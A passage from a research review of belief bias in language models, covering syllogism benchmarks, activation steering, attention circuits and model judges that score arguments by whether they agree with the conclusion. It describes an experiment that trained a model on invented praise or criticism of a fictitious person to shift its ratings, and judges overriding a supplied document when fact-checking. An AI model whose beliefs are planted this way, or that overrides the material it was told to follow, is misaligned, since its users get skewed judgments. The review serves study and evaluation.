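| Gemma3-12B | 100.0 | 83.9 | 76.7 | 86.3 | 0.129 | −0.006 |
| Gemma3-27B | 98.7 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 94.1 | 0.182 | 0.021 |

Averaged over the ten models, plausibility makes a difference of 34 points for valid arguments and 13 for invalid ones. The two differences are equal only in Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5-7B is the extreme case, rejecting 71% of valid arguments with implausible conclusions. But Qwen2.5-32B still accepted almost a third of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions.

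Model size does not reliably predict bias. The 32-billion-parameter model is the least biased of the Qwen3 family, but its Qwen2.5 counterpart has a CE more than five times as high, and the largest Gemma model is more biased than the middle one. On the same scale, the people in the 1983 experiments score 0.47, and those in the experiment by Dube, Rotello and Heit score 0.235. The comparison is rough because the arguments were different, but it gives no reason to think these models are more biased than people.

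In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) replaced the words in syllogisms with letters, as in "all A are B", so that the conclusions were neither plausible nor implausible. Qwen3-14B accepted about 81% of the valid arguments in this form. That is roughly midway between the 97% it accepted with plausible conclusions and the 61% it accepted with implausible ones in the test by Bertolazzi and colleagues. The two sets of arguments only partly overlap, but a plausible conclusion seems to raise the acceptance of valid arguments about as much as an implausible one lowers it.

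### Belief bias or general caution?

In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, the 14 models are on average 10.8 points more accurate when a conclusion's believability matches the argument's validity than when the two conflict. The gap is largest for Llama 3.2 3B, at 46.9 points, and is only about 1 point for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking has a gap of 28.0 points, which is surprising because it reasons at length before answering. A model can also reject valid arguments because it rejects nearly everything.

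That model accepted only 43% of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones. With this test's unequal cells, caution alone can look like belief bias, and the totals make it possible to work out how much of the gap it explains. They imply 18 valid and 20 invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and 58 valid and 64 invalid arguments with the other kind. Suppose a model accepts valid arguments at rate $H$ and invalid ones at rate $F$, regardless of what the conclusion is about. It has no belief bias, but its gap will be

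$$\frac{18H + 64(1-F)}{82} - \frac{58H + 20(1-F)}{78}$$

This is zero for a perfect judge, but usually not for one that makes mistakes. Putting in each model's reported precision and recall gives the following estimates for six of the models:

| Model | Reported gap | Gap expected without belief bias | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.9 | 42.9 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.6 | 23.1 | 8.5 |
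| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 28.0 | 29.8 | −1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 | 2.4 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −13.7 | −24.6 | 10.9 |

The thinking model's apparent bias disappears, as does most of Llama 3.2 3B's. Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, accepts more than half of all invalid arguments. That should have made its gap even more negative, so its reported score hides a tendency to favor believable conclusions. Across all 14 models, about 7 of the 10.8 points come from general caution or leniency combined with the unequal cells.

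These estimates are rough, because the reported rates are averages over four prompts and three randomness settings. The remaining 4 points probably understate the bias, since half of the arguments use made-up words, so their conclusions are neither believable nor unbelievable. But the best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, all judged at least 99% of the arguments correctly, with gaps below 2 points.

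A test made up entirely of valid arguments has the reverse problem, because it rewards leniency. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,000 Japanese syllogisms, all valid and all with conclusions that contradict common knowledge. A model that called every argument valid would score 100%. GPT-4o scored 80% and GPT-5-mini scored 99.7%.

Low scores on this test are hard to interpret too. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, accepted only 7% of the arguments, far below chance. It may have objected to the conclusions, taken the question to be about truth, or been reluctant to accept syllogisms in general. Telling these explanations apart would require its answers to valid arguments with believable conclusions. On more than 300 belief-inconsistent syllogisms from NeuBAROCO, an earlier Japanese collection, Claude 3 Opus scored 61%. The strongest models did somewhat worse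 on NeuBAROCO than on the new test, and GPT-5-mini scored 92% there.

Even so, the scores show that on these 5,000 questions GPT-5-mini almost never makes Qwen3-14B's most common error, which is rejecting valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. We can't tell from the scores whether GPT-5-mini also rejects invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

### Beyond syllogisms

Syllogisms are a small part of logic, and the bias could be peculiar to them. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested 11 models on six sets of problems, including one of their own called CounterLogic. It has 1,800 questions based on nine rules of inference. One of these, disjunctive syllogism, says that if at least one of two statements is true and the first is false, the second must be true. For example:

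> Either no cats are felines or some dogs are not canines. Some cats are felines. Therefore, some dogs are not canines.

This argument is valid, although its conclusion is false. In CounterLogic, GPT-4o rewrites such arguments as short passages followed by a question, so that models can't answer just by recognizing the formula.

Over all six sets, the models averaged 72% when the conclusion agreed with what they knew and 58% when it didn't. These figures cover valid arguments only, so the 14-point gap corresponds to $\Delta_{valid}$, not CE. The gap was much larger on syllogisms (27 points) than on CounterLogic (about 4).

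In CounterLogic, the effect of belief depended heavily on the inference rule. Models were nearly as accurate on conflicting as on agreeing conclusions for simple rules such as "if p then q; p; therefore q", but the gap was about 32 points for disjunctive syllogism and above 30 for a more complicated rule involving two conditionals and a negation. The average gap over the nine equally represented rules is so small that models must have done better on *conflicting* conclusions for some of the others. Joishy and colleagues attribute the large gaps to negation, which also lowers accuracy in general. Longer chains of reasoning didn't widen the gap.

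Some of the six sets measure something looser than belief bias. In two of them, models answer questions about passages that contain altered facts. Only the syllogisms and CounterLogic had labels showing whether each conclusion agreed with common knowledge, so for the other sets the researchers asked the models themselves. The resulting groups were very uneven, with about 15 conflicting cases for each agreeing one in the altered-fact passages. The results for syllogisms and CounterLogic are more trustworthy, and they show that the bias extends beyond syllogisms but varies greatly with the kind of inference.

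Joishy and colleagues also replaced the category names in syllogisms with random strings of letters. Accuracy was highest when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge, lower with the random strings, and lowest when the conclusion conflicted with common knowledge. As in the comparison with letters above, belief helped models in some cases and hurt them in others.

### What written reasoning changes

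Most of the results so far come from models that had to answer at once. When Bertolazzi and colleagues told their models to think step by step first, most of the bias disappeared in most of the ten models. CE fell from 0.348 to 0.096 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 for Qwen3-14B. (Their full table, used above, has 0.095 and 0.017.) All ten models got at least 89% of the arguments right.

Asking the models to reason first didn't help in every case. Qwen3-32B had little bias to begin with, and that bias remained. Qwen2.5-7B still rejected 29% of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions, and with two other wordings of the prompt it mostly answered without reasoning. In Qwen2.5-32B, the remaining bias was more like that of humans. The model now accepted 93% of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions, but also 13% of the invalid ones with plausible conclusions.

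Reasoning also seems to matter for newer commercial models. Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-5-nano at two settings that control how much it reasons before replying. It accepted 98.8% of their valid but unbelievable arguments at the medium setting and 69.2% at the lowest. They also retested GPT-4o on 100 arguments it had wrongly rejected. It got 5 right with the original prompt, 65 with a politely worded version that didn't ask for reasoning, and 87 when asked to reason step by step. The correct answer was "yes" every time, so the retest can't show whether the model reasoned better or was just more inclined to agree.

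Shorter reasoning may help less. Maraia and colleagues told six open models to ignore plausibility and to reason step by step, but to conclude "within a few sentences". They scored each model by multiplying its accuracy by one minus the accuracy gap between agreement and conflict items, so a perfect judge gets 100 and a judge that always answers "valid" gets 50. The average score rose from 58 without reasoning to 72 with it. Mistral-7B's score rose only from 30 to 34, still below the score for always answering "valid".

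All six models did better with letters and no written reasoning than with real words and a few sentences of reasoning. They could evidently handle the logical forms, but still made more mistakes when the arguments used real words. Qwen3-14B scored 83 with the brief reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues also asked the same model to keep its thinking concise, but their results work out to about 97 on this scale. The prompts and arguments differed, so the length of the reasoning may not be the only reason for the gap.

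One of the failures shows how a belief can enter the written steps. The premises were that all cows are mammals and that some mammals are not birds, and the conclusion was that no birds are cows. This doesn't follow, because the premises allow a cow to be a bird. The model called the argument valid, writing that a bird can't be a cow "because a bird is not a mammal". That is true, and would make the argument valid if it were a premise, but the model added it from its own knowledge, much as a reader fills in something obvious that an essay leaves unsaid.

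It may also matter whether a model gives its verdict before or after its reasoning. Joishy and colleagues asked for "Yes" or "No" followed by an explanation. If a model gives its verdict first, the explanation can only justify it. This could be why GPT-4o, nominally reasoning step by step, accepted only 76% of valid syllogisms whose conclusions conflicted with common beliefs, compared with 97% of those whose conclusions agreed with them. The two models in the study that were trained to reason before replying had almost no gap on syllogisms. One of them, o3-mini, scored 89.7% on both kinds.

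Step-by-step prompts made the bias worse in at least one test. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on separating content from logic, reports results on 200 syllogisms for a model it lists as GPT-20B. A simple request to reason raised the content effect from 13.7 to 31.1 points and lowered accuracy from 79% to 65.5%. If this is gpt-oss-20b, as the name suggests, the result is odd, because that model judged more than 98% of the arguments correctly in both the 14-model comparison and the Japanese test. The set-up may be responsible, such as how the program ran the model or read its answers. Whatever the cause, a model's score on one such test does not reliably predict its score with a different prompt.

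### Models released in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test that varies validity and plausibility independently on a leading model released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from *DERELAB* (2026), which examines a related bias by testing whether models properly revise a belief when new evidence conflicts with it. It includes a Gemma 4 model and finds significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. The Gemma 4 model's apparent lack of bias depended on the order of the questions. With extended thinking, Qwen3-32B had almost no bias when reasoning about what is normally true, which agrees with the benefit of written reasoning on syllogisms.

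The newest models would probably show very little bias on the syllogism tests, because the best models of 2025 already made almost no errors on them. But a model that can check every step of an argument doesn't need to rely on plausibility, so a more informative test would use arguments that are hard for the model to check. It would record the model's confidence as well as its verdict.

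## Why does plausibility affect a model's judgment of validity?

A model's verdicts can show that plausibility affects its judgment, but not how. Researchers can investigate this in open models by examining their activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token (a word or part of one) and passes to the next layer. Bertolazzi and colleagues did this in the ten Qwen and Gemma models they had tested for belief bias. They examined the activation of the last token before the answer, because the model chooses between "valid" and "invalid" there.

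### Two directions that overlap

They gave each model two tasks. One was the syllogism test. The other showed the model a conclusion on its own, such as "All evergreens are pines", and asked whether it was true or false. In each layer, they sorted the last-token activations by the answer the model gave and averaged each group. The differences between the averages are

$$v_{validity} = \mu_{valid} - \mu_{invalid}, \qquad v_{plausibility} = \mu_{true} - \mu_{false}$$

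You can picture each difference as an arrow from one group's average to the other's. The model's own answers determine the groups, even when those answers are wrong, so a true statement that the model disbelieves counts as false. If the account is right, the model should be biased against correct but counterintuitive answers in the same way as it is against real falsehoods.

To check that these directions affect the answers, Bertolazzi and colleagues added the validity direction to the activation when the model was going to answer "invalid", and subtracted it when the model was going to answer "valid". This flipped nearly every verdict in late layers and almost none in early layers. The plausibility direction had the same effect on answers of "true" and "false".

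They then measured how closely the two directions align, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{v_{validity} \cdot v_{plausibility}}{\lVert v_{validity}\rVert \, \lVert v_{plausibility}\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the layers where the validity and plausibility directions both worked well, their similarity averaged roughly 0.5 to 0.64 for Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. In one control task, the model judged whether one category includes another, using the same nouns as the syllogisms. In a second, it judged whether a request is harmful. The directions from these tasks had similarities with the validity direction of only 0.10 to 0.13 and −0.12 to −0.17, respectively, so the overlap between validity and plausibility doesn't come merely from shared vocabulary or from having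 two possible answers.

With a similarity of 0.5, moving an activation one unit towards "true" also moves it half a unit towards "valid". An implausible conclusion would therefore push the model towards "invalid", regardless of the premises. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this by adding or subtracting each direction while the model did the other task. The plausibility direction flipped validity verdicts, and the validity direction flipped judgments of truth. The flip rate exceeded 75% in at least one layer for nine of the ten models, and reached about 50% for the tenth, Qwen3-4B.

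The two directions may also overlap because both partly encode general approval, since "valid" and "true" are both ways of saying that something is correct. The controls don't rule this out, because neither requires the model to judge whether something is correct. A better control would have the model judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Bertolazzi and colleagues also don't report whether adding the control directions flips validity verdicts.

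Their evidence comes only from syllogisms and from open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) adds some support from Llama and Gemma 2 models. Valentino, Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read validity and plausibility from the models' activations. Information about both was strongest at the same depth, in the third quarter of the layers, but this doesn't show that the two share a direction in the activations.

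### Does more overlap mean more bias?

Bertolazzi and colleagues compared the overlap with the content effect score (CE) across ten models, with and without written reasoning and with three wordings of the prompt. They left out three of the 60 combinations because the model ignored the instruction to reason. Their regression on the other 57 gives, apart from a small adjustment for each model,

$$CE = -0.260 + 0.557 \times \text{similarity} + 0.188 \times \text{no written reasoning}$$

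where the last term is 1 if the model answers at once and 0 if it reasons first. An increase of 0.1 in similarity goes with an increase of about 0.056 in CE. The link is statistically significant ($p = 0.017$), but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval for the coefficient from 0.10 to 1.01.

Part of this link may come from the method, which sorts arguments by the labels the model gives them. A biased model labels more arguments valid when their conclusions are plausible, so this also partly sorts them by plausibility. On the test set, 67% of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B labelled valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it labelled invalid. That difference could make the validity direction more similar to the plausibility direction, and the effect would be strongest in the most biased models.

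But it can't explain all of the overlap. When Qwen2.5-32B reasoned in writing, the two shares were almost equal, at 53% and 49%, and the directions still overlapped about as much.

### Why does written reasoning help?

Written reasoning removed most of the bias, but across the ten models it did not significantly change the similarity of the plausibility and validity directions ($p = 0.625$). The plausibility direction could also still flip validity verdicts. These results are a puzzle for the account that the overlap between the directions causes the bias.

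Plausibility may affect the verdict more when the model's activations are close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid". Bertolazzi and colleagues plotted the activations for Qwen2.5-32B and found many near the boundary when the model answered immediately. After written reasoning, the activations formed tight groups far from it. An implausible conclusion might then shift them too little to change the verdict. Adding the whole plausibility direction would still change it, because this moves the activation by the full distance between the averages for "true" and "false".

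Bertolazzi and colleagues leave the question open, partly because they measured activations only immediately before the final answer. A model that reasons in writing has often stated its verdict by then, so the directions in those activations may reflect how it repeats a verdict more than how it reached one.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tracked a model's activations as it reasoned to study a related bias, in which a judge passes a mathematics solution with flawed steps because its final answer is right. They trained probes on solutions that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had judged correctly, then applied them to flawed solutions that it went on to pass. The estimated probability that the model represented the solution as valid rose from about 0.5 early in the reasoning to above 0.8 just before the verdict, so the reasoning seems to have led the model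 towards its mistake.

The rise is weaker evidence than it looks because the model's verdict was always right in the training examples. The probes may therefore have learned to detect the coming verdict, in which case their estimate would rise for any solution the model was about to pass. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Sun and colleagues left the flawed steps alone but replaced the activations of the correct final answer with those of a wrong one. This flipped 52% to 86% of the verdicts across four open models.

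A right answer differs from a plausible one because the model can check it by solving the problem. But the experiment shows that a conclusion can influence a verdict even when the model reasons at length. Written reasoning doesn't always help on syllogisms either. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Llama 4 Maverick's content effect rose from 3.8 to 10.1 points when the solved examples in its prompt included step-by-step reasoning.

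### The debiasing vector

If the model confuses validity with plausibility, pushing its activations away from those of the plausibility task should reduce the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues tried this with the vector

$$\mu_{V-P} = \mu_V - \mu_P$$

Here $\mu_V$ is the average activation over the validity questions and $\mu_P$ is the average over the plausibility questions, regardless of the answers. The researchers multiplied the vector by 1.5 and added it at one layer while the model judged arguments without writing out its reasoning. CE fell from 0.348 to 0.072 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 for Qwen3-14B.

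The reported accuracy and CE together determine how well each model did on agreement items and conflict items:

| Model | Agreement items, before | Agreement items, after | Conflict items, before | Conflict items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99% | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97% | 99% | 76% | 95% |

Qwen2.5-32B lost about as much accuracy on agreement items as it gained on conflict items, as you would expect if the vector stopped the model from relying on plausibility but didn't improve its logic. Qwen3-14B improved on conflict items without losing accuracy on agreement items, though its figures are less certain because they depend on a reported accuracy of 96.70%. The paper's main table gives the same accuracy for this model with written reasoning, so one of the two could be a copying error.

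The result supports the account because Bertolazzi and colleagues derived their vector from the theory, without using information about which verdicts are correct. Valentino and colleagues, by contrast, built theirs by comparing correct with biased verdicts. But Bertolazzi and colleagues chose the layer by looking at accuracy and CE, which probably makes the result look stronger than it is.

It is also unclear how the vector works. Adding the same numbers to every activation in a layer doesn't change the differences between them, so the validity and plausibility directions overlap as much as before in that layer, and any separation must happen in later layers. The vector also contains everything else that differs between the two tasks, such as the presence of premises. Testing a random vector of the same length, or one made from two unrelated tasks, would show whether the effect depends on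 plausibility.

### The attention heads that complete a syllogism

A direction describes what a model represents, but not which parts of the model produce it. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for those parts in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They focused on attention heads, which move information between tokens. The model had to complete arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where the right answer is C.

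Early heads raise the score of the wrong answer, B, because B followed "A are" in the first premise. Other heads detect that B appears in both premises, and a head in layer 11 uses this to lower B's score. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, where its score exceeds B's. This group of heads, called a circuit, corrects the model's initial tendency to repeat the first premise.

Kim and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of some heads with its average, which in effect switches them off. Switching off the circuit made the model worse with both letters and real words. Keeping only the circuit restored the model's original performance with letters, and most of it with true premises. The circuit alone was not enough to restore performance with false premises, such as "all people are blond".

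They suggest that heads outside the circuit carry beliefs that interfere with the logic. But if those heads mainly interfered, switching them off should have improved the model's performance with false premises. Its performance stayed below the original level, so on balance the heads seem to have been helping.

Another test gives better evidence that subject matter influences the model's choice. The choice between B and C shouldn't depend on the word used for A. With letters, changing A made no difference on average to the model's preference for C over B. With real words, changing A reduced that preference by 0.66 on the model's internal scoring scale, a drop about three times the size of the original preference, although the effect varied widely between arguments. Changing A can make a sentence odd as well as unbelievable, so the test doesn't isolate belief.

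Kim and colleagues infer that some heads carry beliefs, but they don't identify which ones. Their experiments also don't connect the heads with the two directions that Bertolazzi and colleagues found in much larger models. Kim and colleagues did find similar suppression of the repeated term in several other small models, including Llama 3.2 1B. That model correctly completed all the arguments written with letters, but only 81% of those with true premises and 70% of those with false ones. All the arguments in the main experiments had a valid completion, so the circuit can't explain why models accept invalid arguments.

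### Where the overlap might come from

Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that the overlap between validity and plausibility comes from training data. People usually argue from premises they think are true, so most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true conclusions. A model that learns from such text rarely needs to distinguish "this follows" from "this is true". Exceptions such as logic exercises and proofs by contradiction are probably a small share of the text.

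*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) considers a speaker who chooses at random, with equal probability, among all the sentences that are true in a situation. If "Rex is a dog" entails "Rex is an animal", this speaker is equally likely to say either one whenever Rex is a dog. The paper proves that in text by such speakers, entailment corresponds exactly to a relation between the probabilities of sentences. A model could therefore learn what follows from what by learning which things are true together. The theorem also means that a perfect learner could train on truthful text without confusing truth with logic. If the conjecture is right, real models confuse them because they learn imperfectly.

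Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* how training data can create a truth direction. They trained small models on pairs of statements that were either both true or both false. The models first memorized the facts and later developed a direction that separated true statements from false ones. This direction helped them because the truth of the first statement predicted the truth of the second.

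False premises could cause the bias before the model reaches the conclusion. When Ravfogel and colleagues put two false sentences before a factual statement, Llama 3 8B gave the correct ending about 4.5 times less probability than after two true sentences. A false premise may similarly signal that the text is unreliable and push the model towards "false", and so towards "invalid".

The overlap could also arise because truth directions already depend on context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, trained probes to detect whether Llama 2 7B represents answers to school science questions as true. One probe gave answers an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. A direction that means "true, given the text so far" would naturally resemble one that means "follows from the premises".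 But unrelated premises moved the same probe's estimates almost as much as relevant ones, so such a direction is an unreliable guide to validity.

To test the conjecture, researchers could adapt the method of Ravfogel and colleagues to train small models on texts that differ only in the share of valid arguments that have false premises. As that share rises, both the overlap and CE should fall. Adding valid arguments with true premises and surprising conclusions would show which kind of exception matters. An easier check would be to track the two directions during the training of an open model, including any later training on human preferences, to see when the overlap appears.

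### The comparison with dual-process theory

Bertolazzi and colleagues consider dual-process theory, in which belief is quick and logic is slower, the best explanation of content effects in people. Models' behavior also seems to fit the theory, since most models, like people, show more bias when they answer immediately.

The evidence from inside the models fits the theory less well. Bertolazzi and colleagues cite brain studies that link the two human processes to different regions, whereas a model's representations of validity and plausibility overlap in the same layers. In the theory, deliberation lets logic override belief, but when models write out their reasoning, the overlap remains and the bias sometimes increases. Maraia and colleagues argue that the written steps often repeat the intuition they should correct.

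The overlap more closely resembles the idea from signal detection theory that a believable conclusion makes an argument seem stronger. Acceptance rates can't distinguish this from a lower standard for calling an argument valid, but in a model, researchers could measure each argument's position along the validity direction and see whether a plausible conclusion shifts it. If plausibility shifted valid and invalid arguments equally, the model would still tell them apart just as well. Qwen3-14B seems to get worse at this when conclusions are implausible, so a uniform shift towards "invalid" may not be the whole explanation.

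## Do model judges mark down well-made arguments for conclusions they reject?

Model judges rarely grade syllogisms. When they grade an essay or a debate speech, they have to decide how well the writer has argued in ordinary prose. To test whether belief affects that decision, Zahraei and colleagues asked 15 models to rate the persuasiveness of texts from 1 to 7. They tried four prompts, one of which told the models to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed.

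The texts come from ConvinceQA, a dataset built for the study, with 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims. Of the claims, 473 are matters of opinion, 442 are misinformation and 348 are harmful, such as stereotypes about social groups. The arguments take both sides and range from well-crafted cases to bare assertions, single sentences that state a claim without giving reasons.

The simplest test uses bare assertions. One judge gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6, while human raters gave both sentences a 1. The judge's output praised the second sentence for relying on evidence and scientific consensus, though the sentence cites neither.

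That example is more extreme than most. For 12 of the model versions tested, the average gap between the two sides of a harmful claim ranged from 0.8 points (Qwen3-4B) to 2.6 (Aya Expanse 8B), with a mean of about 1.8 out of a possible 6. The largest gap in the study was 3.4 points, for the open model Tulu-3 on misinformation. Every model favored the side that its training supports.

Zahraei and colleagues also describe bare assertions that scored 6 or 7 while well-crafted arguments for the opposite view scored 1 or 2. Gaps this large can hardly be typical, since two bare assertions differ by only 1.8 points on average. But a judge that gives such scores is giving almost no weight to the argument itself.

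Most of the models are small or old. Many have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. DeepSeek v3.2 is far larger and newer, but it had the second-largest gap on harmful claims, 2.5 points, so size alone doesn't remove the effect. None of the models with reported figures is among the leading models of 2026.

### Why the prompts failed

None of the four prompts eliminated the gap for harmful claims or misinformation. Telling the models to ignore their own views made the gap larger in 35–43% of the conditions. These figures are consistent with the instruction making little difference, because even if it had no effect, chance would make the gap slightly larger about half the time. For an early version of Tulu-3, the average gap on misinformation stayed between 2.40 and 2.44 points with every prompt.

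The models' explanations suggest why. Zahraei and colleagues looked at cases where eight models had scored a bare assertion 5 or higher, and sorted the explanations into three types. In 1% of cases, the model cited specific studies or institutions that the text never mentioned. In 11%, it appealed vaguely to experts or scientific consensus. In the other 88%, it wrote that the text gave no evidence but scored it highly anyway. For example, one model gave a 6 to the claim that you can't tell people's sexual orientation from how they look or act. It wrote that the claim lacked support but called it a "generally accepted truth".

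So the judges had usually read the text correctly. The 88% is a share of the high scores, so it doesn't show how often bare assertions received high scores. A model's explanation is not always a reliable guide to what produced its score, but these explanations are consistent with the numbers. The models seem to count truth as part of persuasiveness even when prompted to judge only the rhetoric.

### Essays, debates and fact-checking

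Persuasiveness is a vague quality, so the researchers tried three other tasks with seven models and 200 claims, half of them misinformation and half harmful stereotypes. In the first, models graded the quality of well-written essays that had the same structure but different conclusions. In the second, they scored two debaters, one arguing the true side and one the false side, whose speeches also had the same structure. The researchers swapped the speaking order to check that it didn't explain the scores. In the third, models fact-checked claims that their training contradicts but that an authoritative document they were given supports.

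Four of the models have figures for all three tasks and for bare assertions. The first three numeric columns show average gaps, in points, on harmful claims. The last shows how often the model overrode the document on misinformation.

| Model | Bare assertions | Essays | Debates | Document overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 | 39% |
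| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 89% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 19% |

The four models rated bare assertions in nearly the same way, but on essays, Gemma-2-9b's penalty for an unwelcome conclusion was fourteen times as large as Llama-3.1-8B's. These models' ratings of bare assertions therefore didn't predict how they would grade essays. Llama graded the essays almost evenly but overrode nearly nine documents in ten, while OLMo-3-7B usually accepted the document.

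Written reasoning removed most of the bias in most models on syllogisms, but it was much less dependable when models judged speeches. Asking for explicit reasoning increased the gap between debaters in 40% of conditions. In the worst case, OLMo's gap on harmful claims rose from 0.36 to 2.86 points. In their written reasoning, the models often cited factual accuracy, although the task was to judge how the speeches were constructed. Working through the steps of a syllogism leads a model back to the premises, but when it judges a speech, it can just as easily use those steps to recall what it knows about the topic.

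### Is truth a fair part of persuasiveness?

True claims are often easier to believe, and a judge might reasonably take that into account. Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, found that human readers' prior beliefs matter more to persuasion than a text's use of language. If a judge is asked which of the two sentences about bleach would convince more people, the second is the sensible answer, and scores of 1 and 6 are a fair prediction.

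The instruction to judge rhetoric alone rules out that reading for bare assertions, and the human raters gave both sentences the same low score. The essays and debates are harder to interpret. Any support an essay offers for a false stereotype must be false, irrelevant or too weak to establish it. A careful grader could mark the essay down for that alone, even if it matches the opposing essay paragraph for paragraph. False premises cause the same problem in the syllogism tests. One solution is to tell the judge to assume that the essay's factual statements are true, as Evans and colleagues told people to do in 1983.

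The fact-checking results are the least clear. Most people would want a model to override a document that recommends bleach as a cure. Overriding it is a mistake only if the model's task is to report what the document supports, much as a judge given an answer key is supposed to follow it.

The judges' beliefs were mostly right in all these misinformation tests, as they are in the syllogism tests. Testing whether a mistaken or baseless belief has the same effect requires a different experiment.

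### The invented person

Zahraei and colleagues invented a man called Dr. Soriel Anvik and trained one version of OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents that praised him and another on 836 that criticized him. Because Anvik doesn't exist, neither the praise nor the criticism is more accurate, so accuracy can't explain any change the training made to the model's ratings of arguments about him.

The model's ratings shifted toward the view it was trained on. After training on the praise, it rated bare assertions in his favor about 1.2 points higher on average, and strong arguments against him 1.0 to 1.1 points lower. After training on the criticism, it rated bare criticism 1.3 points higher and bare praise 1.7 points lower.

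Ratings of some single examples moved by 5 or 6 points, but the averages are more informative because individual ratings were erratic even before this training. The model gave a 1 to "Soriel Anvik is smart" and a 7 to "Soriel Anvik is compassionate", though it had no information about him and neither sentence gives a reason. Ratings that erratic will produce some large changes whatever the training does. The averages, however, come from different prompts for different comparisons and may not be typical of all four.

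Strong arguments against Anvik scored about one point lower when only the model's training changed. This is the study's best evidence that judges mark down good arguments for conclusions they reject. Familiarity with Anvik's name can't explain the drop, because it would have moved scores for praise and criticism in the same direction. The drop also shows that a belief doesn't have to be well founded to affect a judge's scores, so the effect could extend to correct answers that a model wrongly thinks are false.

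Two doubts remain. The strong arguments against Anvik described particular misdeeds, such as giving a hateful speech, and a model trained on praise might disbelieve those details without objecting to the conclusion. The critical version also went through its documents 500 times in training, although the effect had already appeared after 100. That much repetition could attach a general good or bad feeling to a name without teaching the model any definite belief. Training a model on neutral facts, such as where Anvik was born, and then asking it to rate arguments about his birthplace would separate the effect of belief from that of feeling.

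Whatever the explanation, the result matters to anyone who trains a model on their own material. For example, a company that trains a model on its own documents and then uses it to compare arguments about its products may get a judge that favors the company, and ordinary tests of the model's abilities wouldn't reveal this bias.

### Belief or trained aversion?

Developers train models to refuse or condemn harmful statements, so a judge may give a stereotype a low score because its wording resembles something the model learned to condemn, regardless of what the model believes. Zahraei and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9b gave a 7 to the statement that Black people should be allowed to own property and a 1 to the same statement about white people, with the explanation that it perpetuated racism. Belief is an unlikely reason for the low score, since the model would have to believe that white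 people shouldn't be allowed to own property.

The researchers trace such results to lopsided safety data. In WildJailbreak, a public dataset for safety training, they counted 42 claims of white superiority that models should refuse and none of Black superiority. In a second dataset, WildGuardMix, they counted 157 and none. This imbalance makes the explanation plausible, but confirming it would require training a model on a balanced version of the data to see whether the difference disappears.

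Misinformation is a cleaner test of belief, since a model has less reason to recoil from a claim about polygraphs than from a slur. If trained aversion explained everything, the gap should be smaller for misinformation. In Tulu-3 it is larger. Its developers released the model at three stages of training, and these are the average gaps at each stage with the first prompt:

| Stage of training | Harmful claims | Misinformation |
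|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 1.97 | 2.44 |
| Preference tuning | 2.44 | 3.29 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.38 | 3.14 |

In supervised tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. The last stage rewards it for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Preference tuning increased the gap on misinformation by about a third, and the last stage left the gap nearly unchanged.

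Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from the training data, not the optimization method, because it persists through all three stages. That doesn't follow, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, and an early gap will persist unless something removes it. Preference tuning also changed the data and the method together, so one model's history can't show which mattered. Because the comparison begins after supervised tuning, it also can't show how much of the gap came from the original training on ordinary text.

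### Questions without an agreed answer

A judge has less reason to favor one side when a question has no settled answer. For *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), Radharapu, Revel and colleagues collected about 900 questions that people disagree about or that nobody knows the answer to, including moral dilemmas, political controversies, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. Five models answered the questions directly, choosing from options that included "debatable" or a similar reply. They then judged texts of up to 100 words supporting each side, as well as debates between two copies of themselves.

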